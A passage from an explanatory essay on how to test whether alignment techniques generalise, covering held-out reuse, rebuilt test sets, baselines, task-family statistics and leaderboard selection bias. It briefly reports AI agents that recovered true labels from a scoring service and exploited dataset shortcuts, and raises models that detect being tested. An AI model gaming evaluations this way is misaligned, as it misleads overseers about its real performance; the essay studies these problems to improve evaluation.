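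The resulting classifier appeared to be right more than 63% of the time on the held-out half. The analyst had looked at that half only to confirm which features to keep, which many people would consider good practice. But each surviving feature had a small chance correlation with the held-out labels, and 500 of these added up to a large false gain. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, would not have solved the problem, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the features and to check the final classifier.

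Thresholdout limits overfitting to held-out data by putting a program between the researcher and that data. If the training score and the held-out score are close, the program only confirms this. If they are far apart, it reports the held-out score with random noise added. Each answer reveals very little about the held-out examples, so researchers can test many more ideas before the held-out score becomes unreliable. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false gain. When 20 of the features carried information about the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

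Noisy scores, such as those Thresholdout returns, would have made it much harder for the AI agents that Wen and colleagues studied to recover true labels from the scoring service. But they would not have exposed the agents' use of shortcuts specific to the dataset, because Thresholdout only protects estimates of how well a method will do on new examples from the same source.

### A rebuilt ImageNet

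The most direct way to check a heavily used test set is to build another the same way and run the existing methods on it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two labelled image collections that researchers had competed on for almost a decade. For ImageNet, they took photos from the same website and a similar period, and gave human labellers nearly the same instructions. They then tested published models on the new images.

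Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The researchers split such a drop into three parts. If A is a model's accuracy, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the sources they came from:

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The first bracket is the effect of tuning to the old test set. The second is the effect of differences between the two data sources, such as harder new images. The third is chance variation, which should rarely exceed one percentage point with 10,000 new ImageNet images.

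The latest models generally lost less accuracy than older ones. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, while AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking of the models hardly changed. If tuning had caused most of the drop, the latest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most years of tuning.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They recorded how many labellers picked each image as an example of its class, and built three versions of the new test set, all with correctly labelled photos from the same website.

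| New ImageNet test set | Average share of labellers who picked each image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the original in this respect | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Only images that at least 70% of labellers picked | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The images that labellers picked most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

A small difference in how people select test items can move every score by more than ten points. Anyone who tests an alignment technique on fresh data should therefore also run the baseline on that data and compare the gains. If a technique scores 80% against a baseline of 70% on the old data, and 68% against 58% on the new, its score has fallen by 12 points but its gain over the baseline is still 10 points.

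This experiment is encouraging about ordinary tuning, but Recht and colleagues note that tuning might have hurt every model about equally, which would not have changed the ranking. They also suggest that researchers may have been unable to overfit much because the models they tried were so similar. AI agents that invent their own methods and probe the scoring service may not have that limitation. The task and its format also stayed the same, so the stable ranking of image classifiers is little reason to expect the same of lie detectors or debate when the structure of the task changes.

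### Leaving out whole families and tuning the baselines

A harder test is to leave out a whole family of tasks during development. Domain generalisation researchers have done this for years by training image classifiers on several kinds of picture, such as photos, paintings and cartoons, and testing them on another, such as sketches. By 2020 they had published dozens of training methods for this problem.

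*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of these methods with ordinary training on all the pictures together. It used seven datasets and hid one kind of picture at a time during training. Each method got 20 random tries at finding good settings for each hidden kind. The researchers repeated the whole study twice with new random choices, so that a method couldn't win through one lucky search, and trained 45,900 networks in total.

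Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on kinds of data hidden during training, while the best special method averaged 67.2%. No special method beat ordinary training's average by more than one point, regardless of how they chose the settings. Ordinary training also beat the best published results they had found for special methods. On the dataset with paintings, cartoons, photos and sketches, for example, it scored 85.7%, against the earlier record of 84.5%. They credit this mainly to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning, and add that the same improvements might help some of the special methods too. Their study therefore shows that earlier researchers had compared the special methods with weak baselines, but it doesn't show that the methods are worthless.

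Alignment researchers can also make the mistake of comparing a new technique with a weak baseline. Simple prompting methods nearly matched internal coherence maximisation once somebody tried them, and the agents in the automated search had far more time for tuning than the people they competed with. In a fair comparison, the baseline gets the same number of trials, the same amount of compute and the same access to correct answers as the new technique.

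A method's measured accuracy can depend heavily on whether researchers have access to correct answers when they choose its settings. One of the seven datasets has coloured digits, and the link between colour and label changes from one domain to another. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features whose link to the label stays the same in every domain. The table shows its accuracy on the hidden domain for different ways of choosing its settings.

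| How the researchers chose the settings | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on spare examples from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Accuracy on each training domain in turn, after training on the others | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Accuracy on labelled examples from the hidden domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

When settings are chosen using labels from the hidden domain, invariant risk minimisation is almost 12 points ahead of the other method, but the two are about equal without those labels. Good settings exist, but someone without labels for the new task can't find them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete until it includes a rule for choosing its own settings. By that standard, the methods Wen and colleagues retuned for mathematics and code are incomplete unless the retuning follows a rule that needs no correct answers from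 the new task.

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) collects the answers of 65 language models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, and tests how well different methods predict a model's score on 112 tasks the methods haven't seen. The paper studies how capable models are, not how much a technique helps them, but the same design with techniques in place of models would be a much tougher test than adding one or two new datasets.

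### Task families as the unit of evidence

A test with 10,000 questions can measure a technique's gain on one family of tasks very precisely, but it provides only one observation for predicting the gain on other families.

Miller (2024) explains a smaller version of this problem in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Some reading tests ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage will tend to get several of them wrong. On one such test, DROP, treating every question as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points. Allowing for the grouping by passage roughly tripled it, to 1.34. If a model always got either all or none of a passage's questions right, each passage would count as a single observation.

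The same reasoning applies to families of tasks. In another invented example, a technique changes scores on five families by 22, 15, 9, 2 and −3 points, an average gain of 9. Each family's test is large enough that the standard error of each change is only 1 point. If this sampling error is the only uncertainty, the standard error of the average is 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the 95% interval is 9 ± 0.9.

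But the five gains differ from one another by far more than measurement error. Their standard deviation is about 10 points. With families as the unit, the standard error is 10/√5, or about 4.5. Five observations give a poor estimate of the spread, so the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96:

9 ± 2.78 × 4.5, or about −3 to 21

Both intervals are correct. The narrow one is for the average gain on these five families, and the wide one, which includes zero, is for the average gain on all families like them.

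A developer who wants to use the technique on a sixth family needs a wider interval still, because that family will have its own departure from the average:

9 ± 2.78 × 10 × √(1 + 1/5), or about −21 to 39

These calculations assume that the five families are an independent random sample from a population that also contains the sixth, and that gains in that population are roughly normally distributed. Five gains are too few to check whether the distribution is normal, and researchers rarely choose datasets at random. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that about 39% used at least some data because it was easy to get. If the real task differs from the convenient ones, even the widest of these intervals may be too narrow.

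Testing more families would make the estimate of the average gain more precise. If the average and the spread stayed the same, eight families would bring the bottom of the interval above zero. But testing more families wouldn't make the technique safe to use on any particular new one. If the true average is 9 and the true standard deviation is 10, the technique will do harm on about 18% of families, however many the researchers have tested. To predict which ones, they have to find out why the gains differ. Perhaps the judge lacked a document in the three families with the largest gains and had it in the other two. That would suggest using the technique only when the judge lacks the document, but someone who searches five results for a pattern will usually find one, so researchers would have to test the explanation on new families.

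Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The mathematics is already available. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that handles grouped questions and many other complications of model testing with statistical routines that are all decades old. One of the easiest improvements is to run the technique and the baseline on the same questions and analyse the differences in their scores, since questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. In one of Miller's worked examples, this cuts the variance of the estimated difference by a third without extra testing.

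### Removing the structure and putting it back

To tell a conditional technique from an overfitted one, researchers can change only the suspected condition. They have to test the baseline both ways too, because removing the condition may change how hard the task is. Here is an invented result for debate about a set of articles:

| | Judge alone | Judge after a debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge can't read the article | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
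| Judge can read the article | 92% | 93% | 1 point |

This fits the explanation that debate works by passing on hidden information. But a judge who already scores 92% has little room to improve, so almost any technique would show a small gain in the second row. It would be more convincing to hide a quarter, a half and then three-quarters of the article and see whether the gain grows steadily. The researchers could also keep only the questions that judges often get wrong even when they can read the article.

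Removing a cue can also break a technique for reasons unrelated to that cue, as may have happened when Nyoma padded the honest prompts for a lie detector. One useful control would be to pad honest and deceptive prompts equally, which keeps their difference in length.

When a technique seems to depend on some condition, restoring that condition where the technique failed is often more informative than removing it where the technique works. Wen and colleagues write that transfer "requires getting that structure to show up again in the new setting". In their trial on Claude Sonnet 4, the missing structure was a clear preference between replies. Another team could test this explanation by prompting the model differently until it showed clear preferences. If the method then helped, that would be good evidence that it depends on them. If it still did nothing, Wen and colleagues' explanation would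 be wrong or incomplete.

Some tasks also need skills unrelated to the technique. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring those skills separately, for example by checking whether a model can produce the required answer format. This check is especially important in safety tests for agents, because training on chats can damage a model's ability to use tools. If restoring that ability brings the bad behaviour back, the training had only made the model unable to carry it out.

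### Predicting failures in advance

An explanation is more convincing if it was written before the results were known. Chen and colleagues required each AI agent to write a short paper about its method before training began, covering the motivation, the training objective and the data. The system then froze the text so the agent couldn't adjust its reasons to suit its score. A monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way.

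Researchers could also state where the method should fail. Suppose a team names eight new task families and predicts that its technique will help on four and not on the other four. There are 70 ways to pick four families out of eight, so someone who guesses has a 1 in 70 chance of getting them all right. A team will struggle to make such predictions accurately if its technique depends on a shortcut the team doesn't know about.

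The prediction is weak evidence if the failures are obvious, as when a debate protocol fails to help a judge who speaks neither debater's language. A better test uses pairs of tasks that look alike apart from the stated condition, such as the two versions of GPQA in the debate experiments. Even then, correct predictions support the explanation only for the tasks tested, because the technique may depend on other conditions that all eight families happen to meet.

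### Outside evaluators and unreported attempts

An outside evaluator with hidden data can prevent a lot of tuning to the test, but only if the evaluator also controls how many attempts people make and which results they publish. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users write their own prompts and vote between answers from two anonymous models, so its questions keep changing and come from outside the companies that build the models.

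Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would on average be about two standard errors above the true level. The paper acknowledges that some of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

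New questions don't fully prevent tuning to a benchmark, because they tend to resemble the old ones. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain could be a real improvement at answering users' questions. But a company with years of past prompts clearly has an advantage on the next ones, whether or not its models are better elsewhere.

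"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends a public limit on how many private model versions a developer can test at once, such as three, and permanent publication of every score. The same rules would help readers judge alignment techniques. If a team tried 150 variants, readers need to know that to allow for the bias from reporting only the best one. Failed attempts can also show when a technique works. Khan and colleagues listed the datasets on which debate had not helped, and those failures are important evidence that debate depends on hidden information.

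Wen and colleagues note that human researchers usually publish only what worked, whereas automated researchers record every failed attempt by default. Automated searches worsen the selection problem by trying so many variants, but these records could also make it easier to correct.

A hidden dataset also becomes less independent once someone uses it to make a choice. Chen and colleagues, for example, used their hidden benchmarks to pick methods for further study.

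### When the real task has no labels

All of these tests need correct answers, but people want supervision techniques mainly for tasks where none are available. Bowkis and colleagues make this objection in their paper on automated alignment research. If nobody can evaluate performance on the true task, nobody can directly measure whether a technique generalises to it.

For example, a model might have to design an experiment to reveal whether another model is honest. Since few people can judge such designs reliably, developers might train the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that the skill carries over to designing experiments. They could check its predictions on held-out tests. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the model will learn to predict flawed results, and the held-out tests won't reveal the problem because they have the same flaws.

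Testing is still useful despite this objection, because failure on tasks with known answers is a good reason not to trust a technique on harder ones. Success on those tasks is much less informative, though researchers have several ways to learn more from it.

One reply is that if experiments on labelled tasks show why a technique works, an overseer can look for the same conditions on the real task, though checking some of them requires the missing labels. Bowkis and colleagues themselves suggest that a detailed understanding of how models generalise could remove the need to measure performance on the true task. Researchers still seem far from that understanding, since they disagree about why the confidence loss works and why safety training on advice chats carries over to agents.

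Researchers could also measure a technique's gain at several levels of difficulty and use the trend to predict its gain on tasks too hard for people to label. They could practise on tasks with known answers by hiding the labels for the hardest levels, forecasting the gain there, and then checking the forecast. A technique whose gain shrinks steadily as tasks get harder would be a poor choice, even if its average gain looked good.

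But a regular trend can still mislead. In the ImageNet experiment, a straight line predicted the new scores very well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that scores 80% on the old test should score about 69% on the new one. Recht and colleagues could fit the line relating old scores to new ones only because they had labels for the new images. When they chose the images that labellers picked most often, the points followed a different line, and scores rose slightly instead of falling. Someone with only the old scores couldn't have known which line applied. With alignment techniques, the trend may also break where people can no longer judge the answers, and there they can't supply the labels needed to check it.

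Stress datasets, like those Canavan and colleagues built with rare positives or unanswerable questions, can reproduce known difficulties of the real task while still having correct answers to score against. But they cover only difficulties someone has thought of.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose two kinds of stand-in task. In one, experts can judge the work but the overseers in the experiment can't, as in sandwiching. In the other, a model works on a finished research project whose results came out after the model's training data ends. For example, it might get the team's notes and code up to some point and continue from there. The second kind is closer to real alignment research than most benchmarks. However, people managed to finish those projects and judge the results, so the sample leaves out problems that were too hard for them. The published answer may also be wrong.

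A developer could combine all of this evidence, but the pieces may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose five tests each have a 20% chance of passing a bad technique. If their mistakes are independent, a bad technique passes all five about once in 3,000 cases. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all five rest on the same false assumption, such as that the model can't tell it is being tested, and that any technique would then pass them. A bad technique now passes all five in about 10% of cases. Adding five more tests with the same assumption would hardly change that figure, but adding one test without it could lower it a lot. Bowkis and colleagues consider such hidden links between pieces of evidence one of the main ways a safety assessment could become overconfident, particularly if copies of the same AI model produced the research.

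Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept that every method for unfamiliar data rests on an assumption that nobody can test beforehand. They compare this to Newton's theory of gravitation, which people could keep trying to refute but could never prove, and write that "only time can tell" whether a method was a good choice. That may be acceptable for an image classifier, since people can usually notice its mistakes and replace it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on learning from mistakes, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.
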